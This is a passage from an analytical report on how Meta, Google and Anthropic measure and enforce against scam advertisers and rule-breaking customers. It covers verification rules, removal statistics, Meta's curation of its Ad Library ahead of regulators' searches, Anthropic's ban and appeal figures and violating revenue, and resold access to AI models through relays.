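That seems to have happened in Tainan, a city in southern Taiwan. According to 蘇, Meta discovered that a local advertising company was placing many advertisements that used fake investment experts to draw people into chat groups on other services. Meta closed the accounts and told the government. Prosecutors and police then broke up a gang that had used the company as a front. An identity check doesn't stop a real company from committing fraud, but it gives the police a real company to investigate instead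 of a false address like Beijing Tengze's.

Scammers can also reach users without advertisements, which advertiser verification does not prevent. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day through unpaid posts, messages and listings, more than through advertisements. Taiwan's ministry has asked platforms to add warnings to private messages and friend requests.

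None of this is a good reason to refuse verification, because its main value is in making other measures work better. The best defence of Meta's 95 per cent threshold was that a banned scammer can return the next day. If he first has to find someone else willing to lend a name and a bank account, a ban might prevent half the harm he would do. A company that thinks a wrongful ban is no worse than a missed scammer should then ban advertisers at 67 per cent certainty. Taiwan's ministry seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its priorities for 2026 include stricter identity checks on high-risk accounts and better blacklists to keep related accounts from getting back in.

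An identity check is also easier on honest advertisers than a ban. A platform that asks everyone for identification doesn't have to accuse anyone, and an honest shop that fails the check can try again with better documents. This matters most for new advertisers, who have no record to be judged on. Foreign advertisers are harder to deal with. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025), the authorities wanted to restrict overseas advertising but hesitated for fear of also blocking legitimate businesses. The police suggested instead that platforms permanently refuse anyone who had previously placed an investment scam, which works only if the platform can recognise that person.

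Google's experience is harder to interpret. In April 2025 Meta reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on its own platforms than on Google. Verification may be one reason, but Meta gave no reason in the review, and Google differs from Meta in many other ways.

### What other governments require

By the end of 2025 only a few markets, including Taiwan and Singapore, had made platforms verify all advertisers. Singapore had a strong reason to do so because its police reported in February 2024 that more than 90 per cent of social media fraud victims there had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram. In December 2025 its home affairs ministry said it would widen the existing requirements, which include making Meta use facial recognition against people who impersonate public figures. The ministry also asked Meta for a formal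 explanation after receiving questions from Reuters.

The European Union is pressing Meta through a more general law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess serious risks and take reasonable measures against them. In its provisional findings of December 2026, the European Commission named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to find out who is behind the advertisements it shows. It also found that the scam risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission could still accept other measures, whereas Taiwan makes verification compulsory.

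AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reported that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and listed advertiser verification among its existing measures. Meta does verify advertisers, but by Stone's figure about 30 per cent of its revenue still came from unverified ones at the end of 2025. Some member states want quick punishment. Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026) reported that Poland's digital affairs minister asked the Commission in August to fine Meta €250 million, roughly a fortieth of the legal maximum.

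A requirement to verify every advertiser would probably achieve more in the EU than a €250 million fine, which Meta could pay with about half a day's revenue and change nothing. If Meta had to verify advertisers in all 27 countries at once, blocked scammers would have fewer rich markets to move to, the largest being the United States.

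## Google's enforcement statistics and Meta's Ad Library searches

Taiwan's government and Meta arrived at very different figures for the fall in scam advertisements there. Platforms' published figures on their own enforcement are even harder to interpret, because outsiders usually can't check them.

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, published in April 2026, states that the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024, and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, down from 39.2 million. Google also says it stopped more than 99 per cent of violating advertisements before anyone saw them and cut wrongful suspensions by 80 per cent. It gives much of the credit to Gemini, its AI model. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, Gemini weighs signals such as an account's age and the pattern of its campaigns,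 whereas older systems relied on keywords.

### Removals and prevalence

The number of advertisements Google removes depends on how many violating ones people submit and what share of them Google catches. Google removed 5.1 billion in 2024 and 8.3 billion in 2025. If it caught 80 per cent in 2024, people submitted about 6.4 billion and it missed 1.3 billion. If it still caught 80 per cent in 2025, people submitted 10.4 billion and it missed 2.1 billion, a rise of about 60 per cent. If it caught 95 per cent in 2025, people submitted 8.7 billion and it missed about 440 million, a fall of two-thirds. The removal totals therefore don't show whether more or fewer violations got through. A figure for prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules, would be more useful to them, but Google's report doesn't include one.

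Google may also have changed how it treats some advertisements. It removes some and restricts others, which can still run but with limits on, for example, placement or audience. The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, and PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, give the totals for earlier years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements blocked or removed | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
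| Advertisements restricted | 6.9 billion | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Both together | 12.4 billion | 14.2 billion | 13.1 billion |
| Accounts suspended | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |

Google's removals of advertisements rose by 63 per cent in 2025, but removals and restrictions together fell by 8 per cent. PPC Land suggests that Google now removes some advertisements it used to restrict, though Google hasn't confirmed this. If so, part of the increase in removals comes from harsher treatment of advertisements that Google was already catching.

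Most of the 8.3 billion advertisements had little to do with fraud. Google links 602 million of them, about 7 per cent, most closely with scams. Trademark violations accounted for 373 million, though one advertisement can count in several categories. Google's *Ads Safety Report 2024* put scam removals at 415 million. The 45 per cent rise over the following year could again mean more scams or better detection.

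Removal counts are even less useful for comparing companies. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers 1.58 billion moderation actions, on posts as well as advertisements, that eight platforms reported to a public EU database over eight months. TikTok reported 646 million and X reported 628,000, but TikTok surely did not have a thousand times as much abuse. The same caution applies to comparisons with the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026.

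### The 99 per cent

Google describes the 99 per cent in one sentence as a share of the 8.3 billion advertisements it blocked or removed, and in another as a share of all "policy-violating ads", a total it can't count. The figure leaves out scams that Google never noticed, as does Meta's claim to have removed 92 per cent of scam advertisements before anyone reported them.

The remaining 1 per cent could also be large, at up to 83 million advertisements that Google removed only after they had started running. Google doesn't say how many people saw them.

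The percentage also counts attempts rather than advertisers. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 versions of a scam advertisement, and scammers use AI to write new versions until one gets through. Each scammer would need about 100 tries on average, so Google would stop 99 per cent of the advertisements even though every scammer got one onto the site. In practice, Google would suspend many of them before their hundredth try. But the rate can improve just because scammers try more often, and Google says that they now use AI to produce deceptive advertisements in bulk.

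### Blocking the advertisement or closing the account

Google suspended 14.3 million fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024. Marketing Mind's *We Stopped 99% Of Violating Ads Before They Were Served In 2025* quotes Keerat Sharma, Google's vice president in charge of advertising safety, as saying the company could now act more precisely "at the creative level", meaning on single advertisements. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new advertisements in its main search format as soon as advertisers submitted them.

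The change from 2024 to 2025 is smaller than it looks because 2024 was an unusual year. Google removed about 430 advertisements for every account it suspended in 2023, 130 in 2024 and 330 in 2025. It tripled its suspensions in 2024, then partly reversed that increase in 2025.

Blocking a single advertisement harms an honest business much less than suspending its account, because the business can correct a rejected advertisement in minutes, while a suspension stops all its advertising. Google can therefore block advertisements that are only fairly suspicious, and if it does so before they are displayed, no user sees them.

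The scammer, however, keeps his account, and an instant rejection shows him what the filter catches. *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated cases on Meta's platforms in which one scam advertisement was removed for breaking the rules while others with the same web address and message kept running. Ten advertisers had placed 56 per cent of the scam advertisements in the study. Removing those ten would have done more than deleting their 2.5 million advertisements one by one, at least until they came back. Returning would be harder at Google, which has verified most of its advertisers and can recognise a suspended one by his identity.

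Google removed about 80 scam advertisements for each scam account it suspended in 2024 and about 150 in 2025. It may have let scammers make more attempts before closing their accounts, or scammers may have submitted more advertisements at once. Sharma said that Google suspended most of the 4 million scam accounts before they had run any advertisements, which makes the first explanation less worrying. Removing advertisements and suspending accounts also work well together if Google blocks doubtful advertisements immediately and closes an account when its rejections add up.

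Google first announced its 80 per cent cut in wrongful suspensions in November 2025. Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* also reports that the company now resolves 99 per cent of appeals within 24 hours, but it doesn't give the number of wrongful suspensions before or after the cut. If fewer mistakes explained the whole fall in suspensions, Google must have wrongly suspended about 18 million accounts in 2024, nearly half the total. Either Google made mistakes on that scale, or most of the fall had another cause, such as fewer fraudulent sign-ups or a decision to close fewer guilty accounts.

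Google doesn't explain how it recognises a wrongful suspension either. If it counts successful appeals, it misses every honest advertiser who gave up. StubGroup's *I Analyzed Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026) says that the number of wrongly suspended businesses asking the agency for help has not noticeably dropped. This is weak evidence, because StubGroup sells that help and its clients are not a random sample. StubGroup also noticed that Google's 2024 report gave 39.2 million suspensions as both the worldwide total and the US total, an error that an auditor should have caught.

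### What Meta learned from Japan's searches

Outsiders can check a platform's claims by looking for scams themselves. Meta's Ad Library, opened in 2018, lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024, Japanese regulators alarmed by fake investments and celebrity endorsements were searching it to judge how well Meta was policing scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser.

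Horwitz found that Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Meta's platforms. In their documents, they described the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements a week, and they found none on the last four days of the campaign. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent member of the ruling party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

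Meta then used the method elsewhere, including in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built lists of keywords for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, and so that Meta's systems rechecked every advertisement that a new search returned. Managers proposed removing keyword search, but the company decided against it for fear of angering regulators.

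Stone said this was not misleading, because the deleted advertisements also left the platform. He argued that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams for users. The first point is a real defence, because regulators wanted Meta to remove those advertisements, and the names of celebrities whom scammers impersonate are a sensible place to start looking.

His second point is only slightly true if the searches cover a small part of the problem. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running in Japan and the regulators' keywords find 500 of them. Once Meta deletes those 500, the regulators' searches find none, although 95 per cent of the advertisements are still running. The searches were a fair test only while Meta treated the advertisements they found like all the others. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called Meta's practice of deleting what the regulators would find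 "regulatory theater".

Deleting an advertisement from the library also removes the public record that Meta ever ran it. This makes it harder for a regulator to learn how many scams people saw before Meta acted.

### Counting from outside

A year later, in a study commissioned by Austria's regulator, *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) searched the library for phrases typical of eight kinds of fraudulent or dubious advertising. They found 634,000 advertisements over three months, of which Meta had already removed 62 per cent. When they repeated one search that had produced nearly 2,300 results, they got none, although EU law requires platforms to keep the records for at least a year. They dropped some celebrities' names because text searches returned nothing even where they knew advertisements existed. They couldn't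 tell whether this was a technical fault or deliberate.

The 634,000 is a minimum, since a keyword search misses scams that use other words. The researchers also couldn't calculate the prevalence of scams from it, because they had no overview of all advertisements for comparison.

Corrons and his co-authors, who work for the cybersecurity company Gen, collected 14.6 million English-language advertisements from the EU and Britain over 23 days and checked where the links led. They classed 31 per cent as leading to scams or malicious software. Those advertisements received only 304 million of the 10.8 billion views, or about 3 per cent. They averaged 67 views each, compared with about 1,000 for the others. A reviewer would therefore have to remove 31 per cent of the advertisements to eliminate about 3 per cent of what users saw. Gen sells protection against scams, so it has a reason to emphasise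 the larger figure, while a platform has a reason to emphasise the smaller one.

Reports from outsiders also affect the platforms' own figures. Meta removed 92 per cent of scam advertisements in 2025 before anyone reported them, but it removed about 13 million only after a report. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes how reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group, led Meta to take down pages that had run an estimated 5.9 million advertisements. That total includes illegal gambling, which Meta may count separately. Still, if one group can prompt nearly half of the removals that followed a report, the 92 per cent partly depends on how many people are looking, and a few more such groups would lower it even if Meta's own work stayed the same.

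BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) covers 893 advertisements that consumer groups in 13 countries reported as fraudulent to Meta, TikTok and Google. The platforms took down 243 after the reports, and another 185 had disappeared before anyone reviewed them. Meta rejected 43 per cent of the reports it received. Google removed 18 of the 30 advertisements reported to it, but 30 is too few to say much about its enforcement. The groups chose which advertisements to report, so the results show how platforms respond to complaints but not how common scams are.

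### Sampling what users see

A sound measure of prevalence would start with a random sample of views. An outside auditor could draw 10,000 from a platform's records and check each advertisement. If a share *p* of a sample of size *n* turns out to be scams, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 scams in a sample of 10,000 views, the estimated prevalence is 3 per cent, give or take a third of a percentage point. If a new rule then cut scams by 29 per cent, a second sample would almost certainly show the drop. At five minutes a view, each sample would take about 830 hours, less than half a year's work for one person.

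Auditors should draw the sample after the views have happened, so that the platform can't remove scams from it first, and should compare the platform's records with what volunteers see on their own phones, in case some ads are missing. They also need their own definition of a scam, since Meta's left out most of the cases that Singapore's police reported. They would have to open each link as an ordinary user does, because scammers show reviewers a harmless page. Even so, they would miss some investment scams that become clear only weeks later in a private chat.

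Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly label 1 per cent of honest advertisements as scams, they will measure a true prevalence of 3 per cent as about 4 per cent. They would still detect a fall in prevalence if their error rate stayed the same. The published result should state its denominator, for example scams per 1,000 views in Germany in May. A separate sample of 1,000 suspended accounts would show how often the platform punishes honest advertisers, including those who never appealed.

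Random checks could also deter scammers. In *Audited Auctions*, Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) propose that platforms audit a random share of advertisers and charge each one a penalty based on the harm its advertising does to others. The penalty must be larger when audits are rarer. If an advertiser does $500 of harm and the platform audits one advertiser in 100, the penalty must be $50,000 for the advertiser's expected cost to equal the harm. In their model, sufficiently harmful advertisers stop bidding, and the others still have no reason to misstate what an advertisement is worth to them.

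But a scammer who rented an account for $30 would abandon it rather than pay $50,000. The platform would need either a deposit, which would be hard on small honest businesses, or the advertiser's verified identity, so that it could pursue them for the money.

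## Anthropic's account bans and its income from rule-breaking customers

Anthropic regularly reports how many accounts it banned in each half-year, how many appeals it received and how many succeeded. When it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it also estimated how much of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Google publishes how many advertisers it suspends but not how many it suspends by mistake, and the public learned what Meta earns from rule-breaking advertisers only through leaked documents.

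### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic's figures start in the second half of 2024. The percentages below come from its rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 per cent | 4 per cent |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 per cent | 3 per cent |
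| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 per cent | 3 per cent |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 per cent | 11 per cent |

Bans fell by 37 per cent in early 2025, although the business was growing quickly, and rose eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026. As with Google's removals, these totals don't show whether abuse increased or Anthropic caught more of it. Growth probably explains part of the latest rise, since Anthropic's revenue rose nearly fivefold between the same two half-years, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). But about 80 per cent of that revenue came from customers who pay by use, many of them businesses running long automated jobs, so the number of users probably grew less than revenue did.

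Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and could not have examined 11.4 million accounts one at a time. Spending ten minutes on each would have kept about 2,100 people busy for the whole six months. Either software made most of the decisions or reviewers closed many linked accounts at once. About 70 people could handle 398,000 appeals at the same speed.

### Why appeals don't reveal the share of wrongful bans

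In early 2026, 11 per cent of appeals succeeded. Bans on about 11 million accounts were never appealed, and those accounts may be very different from the ones whose bans were, so the error rate for all bans may not be 11 per cent. If it was, Anthropic wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. An honest customer who needs Claude for her work has a good reason to appeal, while a student with a free account may open another instead. A scammer with fifty accounts may not bother to appeal any of the bans, or he may appeal all fifty because he loses nothing by trying.

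Suppose that only wrongly banned people win their appeals. If a share *a* of them appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, then

$$\text{wrongful bans} = \frac{42{,}000}{a \times s}$$

The result depends almost entirely on two numbers that Anthropic has not published and may not know.

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all 11.4 million bans |
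|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 42,000 | 0.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 105,000 | 0.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 840,000 | 7 per cent |
| 3.5 per cent | 50 per cent | 2.4 million | 21 per cent |

The last row assumes that wrongly banned people appeal no more often than everyone else, which is probably too pessimistic. The first row assumes that everyone appeals and that Anthropic never rejects a valid appeal, which can't be true. As with suspended advertisers, an outside audit of a random sample of banned accounts would narrow the range far more than better statistics on appeals.

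Even the true number of wrongful bans wouldn't be enough to calculate the false-positive rate, which also depends on the number of honest users. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, points out that Anthropic's share-sale filing gives neither daily nor monthly user numbers.

The rise in the success rate of appeals from 3 to 11 per cent suggests that something changed. Anthropic may have introduced a new detector that makes more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more generous, or more innocent people may have learned to appeal. If a new detector's bans produced half of the appeals, and 3 per cent of appeals against the older kinds of ban still succeeded, then about 19 per cent of appeals against the new detector's bans must have succeeded to bring the average to 11.

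### One total for many kinds of violation

In its reports on late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentions only violations of its usage policy. From the second half of 2025, it also lists breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products. Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier totals excluded bans for these breaches. If they did, some of the increase since then comes from counting more kinds of ban.

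The total therefore combines people who did very different amounts of harm. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so a programmer in Shanghai who uses it to fix a bug breaks the regional rule. That programmer's ban counts the same as one for someone in London who breaks the usage policy by writing phishing emails with Claude. According to 华尔街见闻, users in mainland China probably regard Claude as the AI product that bans the most accounts. If regional bans make up most of the 11.4 million, the figure is a poor measure of how well Anthropic stops fraud or hacking.

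Regional bans may also explain some of the successful appeals. A Chinese engineer who has moved to Singapore, where Claude is available, may pay with a Chinese card and keep a Chinese phone number. A detector could mistake her for someone in Shanghai who hides his location. She can prove where she lives, so her appeal should succeed. Such appeals would raise the success rate without any change in how accurately Anthropic identifies scammers.

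Anthropic gives more detail about child abuse material than about its account bans. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the American centre that collects them for the police. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 from software that recognises new ones. A similar breakdown of bans, by the rule broken and by whether the account had ever paid, would make the total number of bans much more useful.

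### Between 5 and 7 per cent of revenue

Anthropic filed a description of its business and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, as companies must before selling shares to the American public, and amended it on 2 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated that customers whose use broke its rules had brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) identifies these rules as Anthropic's usage policies and commercial terms. Revenue for those months was $33.242 billion, so by that estimate Anthropic earned about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion from these customers, whom it did not name.

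Most of this money probably came from large customers, though most of the banned accounts are small. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that about 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. If rule-breakers follow the same pattern, large customers supplied between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion of the revenue from rule-breaking, and only a few hundred large customers may be breaking the rules. Anthropic could ban millions of small accounts without reducing this income much, but closing a few hundred large ones could halve it.

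The estimate covers only violations that Anthropic found, so it may rise as detection improves, even if violators' true share of revenue falls. Suppose violators account for 10 per cent of revenue and Anthropic finds 60 per cent of them by value. It reports 6 per cent. If violators then fall to 8 per cent of revenue and Anthropic finds 90 per cent of them, it reports 7.2 per cent.

The estimate may also be too high in one respect, because it seems to count what a customer paid before Anthropic limited or ended the customer's access, which could include payments for legitimate work. If a software company spent $10 million on Claude, and $100,000 of that paid for requests that broke the rules, this method would add the full $10 million to the total.

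### The stricter enforcement of August and September

Anthropic said that in August and September 2026 it expanded its systems for finding violations and restricting accounts, and that it expected the violators' share of revenue to shrink. It warned investors that this could reduce revenue and growth, but gave no estimate of how much.

Revenue growth did slow at about that time, from 144 per cent between the first and second quarters to 47 per cent between the second and third. Enforcement can explain little of the difference. If violators would have supplied 7 per cent of third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic had removed all of them on 1 August, it would have lost about $830 million. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by 54 per cent, still far below 144. The conclusion would change only if violators' share of revenue had been much higher in the summer than in the rest of the year.

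There are other possible explanations. Anthropic attributed about $600 million of lost revenue to new model prices and contractual discounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames weak reception of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly a summer dip.

Anthropic also warned that banned users may get around its safeguards or return through replacement accounts, so that revenue from them continues or reappears. Meta's staff made nearly the same prediction about the Chinese advertisers they proposed to remove. A company keeps the revenue when a ban fails to keep a customer out, so Anthropic could report very large numbers of bans and still lose little income. To know whether the stricter enforcement worked, an outsider would need the share of banned users' spending that returned within a period such as three months.

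### How the estimate compares with Meta's

Meta's projection of 10.1 per cent for 2024 is higher than Anthropic's 5 to 7 per cent, but the two companies counted different things.

| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 10.1 per cent | 5 to 7 per cent |
| Amount | About $16 billion in 2024 | $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in nine months of 2026 |
| Rules that count | Bans on scams and prohibited goods | Usage policies and commercial terms |
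| Who counts | Proven violators, suspects and some honest advertisers who resembled them | Customers whose violations Anthropic identified |
| How the public learned of it | Leaked documents | A filing to investors |

Anthropic's estimate leaves out anyone it has not caught, but includes customers who broke commercial terms and may have defrauded nobody. If Anthropic had counted as Meta did, it would have added suspects and removed many customers who had only breached their contracts, so the result could be higher or lower than 7 per cent.

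The two companies were also paid at different stages. Meta kept taking money from advertisers it already suspected, as long as they stayed below its 95 per cent threshold. Anthropic describes its violating revenue as money recorded before it restricted the customer. Like Meta, Anthropic earns income as it provides the service, and it may discover a violation only later.

But Anthropic may have earned the money "before it restricted the customer" without suspecting anything, or while it spent months investigating a customer it already suspected. It acknowledged that identifying a breach and responding to it can take time. If nearly all of the money came in before the first suspicion, Anthropic has a detection problem, but if much of it came in afterwards, its position is closer to Meta's. The most useful number Anthropic could add is its revenue from each violator after the first flag.

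The figure suggests that Anthropic has acted on a larger scale than Meta's staff could. Meta's enforcement limit of 0.15 per cent of revenue would have let Anthropic give up about $50 million over the nine months, before counting any replacement income. Anthropic says it limited or ended access for customers worth at least 33 times as much. The comparison is weaker if "limited" includes slightly lower usage allowances, since customers with those could still bring in a lot of income.

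Anthropic has its own reasons to act against some of these customers. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the filing's warnings about China. Anthropic says that others have tried to copy its models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A customer who does this pays Anthropic but may later compete with it. Anthropic also warns that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology could bring regulatory action. Government action had already disrupted its sales. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access to them until the government lifted the restrictions.

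Distillers and unauthorised resellers have a high *C*<sub>miss</sub> in the formula for a ban threshold, even if Anthropic counts only its own costs. A fraudster who asks Claude for phishing emails is more like a scammer on Meta, because he pays his bill and his victims suffer the loss. The 5 to 7 per cent figure includes both kinds of customer. Anthropic could halve it by removing distillers and unauthorised resellers, without becoming any stricter with fraudsters.

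Anthropic's legal form should help fraud victims somewhat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". An independent trust can also choose a majority of the company's directors. If the directors take their duty seriously, they should weigh the harm to fraud victims, which should lower the threshold for a ban. But the directors decide how to strike the balance, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance, not AI safety. He also thinks Anthropic played down in the filing how much it would give up for safety.

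Anthropic told investors that a gap between providing a service and detecting its misuse is common across the industry. If so, OpenAI, Google and other developers also earn income from customers who break their rules. To compare developers fairly, each would need to use the same list of rules, say whether it counts all income from a rule-breaking customer or only income from the offending requests, and separate income earned before it first suspected the customer from income earned after. Otherwise, a developer that looks harder for violations could appear to have more of them.

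### What a banned customer's computing power is worth

An AI developer needs chips to answer every request, and Anthropic has been short of them. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when its customers or researchers need it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that if new data centres are late, Anthropic must limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity.

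When capacity is scarce, banning a customer frees capacity that Anthropic can use. The value of that capacity depends on what Anthropic would otherwise pay for it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar of sales. If short-term capacity costs twice as much, banning a customer who pays $1 would free capacity worth about 30 cents.

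| State of Anthropic's capacity | What the ban saves or brings in | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips stand idle, but Anthropic must pay for them anyway | Nothing | $1.00 |
| Anthropic fills a shortage with short-term contracts | 30 cents of rent | 70 cents |
| Anthropic can't get more chips and is turning customers away | $1 from the next customer | None |

A chip shortage lowers the cost of a ban but removes it completely only in the last case. In the third quarter Anthropic could still buy more computing capacity, so the middle row probably describes its situation best. If each dollar of lost revenue cost it 70 cents, giving up all of its violating revenue would have cost between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion over the nine months. That would have roughly doubled its operating loss, which was $1.26 billion.

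These calculations leave out research, which could make the chips more valuable. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent on serving customers. If the capacity freed by banning a customer helps Anthropic finish its next model sooner, that capacity may be worth more than the rent it saves.

They also leave out growth in customers' spending, which makes losing a customer more expensive. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, excluding individual subscribers, so the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. At that rate, a business that pays $10,000 this year might pay $90,000 next year. A manager who considers only this quarter's bill would underestimate the cost of a ban, and one who expects the growth to continue would hesitate to close the account.

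Anthropic's financial incentive to ban a customer also depends on how the customer pays. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic records the computing costs of free users as a sales and marketing expense. Banning a free account loses no current revenue and saves some capacity, though it may lose a future subscriber. Subscribers pay a fixed price, so those who share an account or run it day and night can cost more than they pay. Customers who pay by use bring in more revenue as they use more, whatever they use it for.

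Anthropic therefore has the strongest financial reason to be strict with free and heavily used subscription accounts, and the weakest with large customers who pay by use. This doesn't prove it treats the two groups differently, but it makes the 11.4 million bans weak evidence that it is willing to give up money. The 5 to 7 per cent figure is better evidence, because it concerns customers who paid.

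Meta's largest advertisers could collect hundreds of strikes before Meta shut them down, and Anthropic would be similarly tempted to be lenient if one of its largest customers broke the rules. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion each on average, as much as the lower estimate for all the violators combined. There is no sign that any of the five broke the rules, but the rules are hardest to enforce against them.

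### When the chips are no longer scarce

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, according to DoNews' *7 美元控住 50.1% 投票权*. But its customers can often reduce their use or leave at short notice. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for these commitments.

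If demand falls short, Anthropic moves from the middle row of the last table to the first, and it loses the full revenue of every customer it bans. One supplier, SpaceX's AI business, could cost it about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, which DoNews expects in December 2026. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. A bad year would then put Anthropic under pressure that Meta has never faced, because Anthropic would have to pay for idle chips until it found another customer. When Meta bans a scammer, the next bidder in the auction takes his place.

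## Resold access to AI models and copying through false accounts

Meta earned money from many of the scammers it failed to remove, so its record can't show how much of the failure came from a lack of will and how much from the difficulty of the task. Anthropic's efforts to remove customers who use Claude to train competing models are a better test of the difficulty, because Anthropic has a strong interest in removing them. These customers have kept coming back, often through resellers that resemble the Chinese advertising agencies.

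### Why people buy resold access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI bars Chinese users too. Many people in China want the models anyway. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. 안's *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026) reports that resold access costs about a tenth of the official price.

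The resellers can charge so little because they rarely pay the official price. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some pool free credits, unused allowances and student discounts, while others may use accounts opened with stolen cards. The agencies that rented protected Facebook accounts to Horwitz charged him extra for breaking the rules, but AI resellers offer a discount. The discount probably attracts some buyers who only want to save money, so lifting the ban on China would shrink the market without ending it.

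The reseller's main tool is a relay, a server that pools many accounts and gives each customer a separate key. The developer sees only the relay. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000. The relays in the first count were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single company could shut down the trade.

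A relay can hide the customers a developer most needs to know about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. Closing the account would not stop that customer from buying access through another reseller.

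Most buyers probably just want to use the models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a market supported by students, professors and software developers as well as AI companies. But some buyers want the models' answers to train models of their own, a practice called distillation.

Copying a model doesn't always take many of its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

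### What Anthropic found

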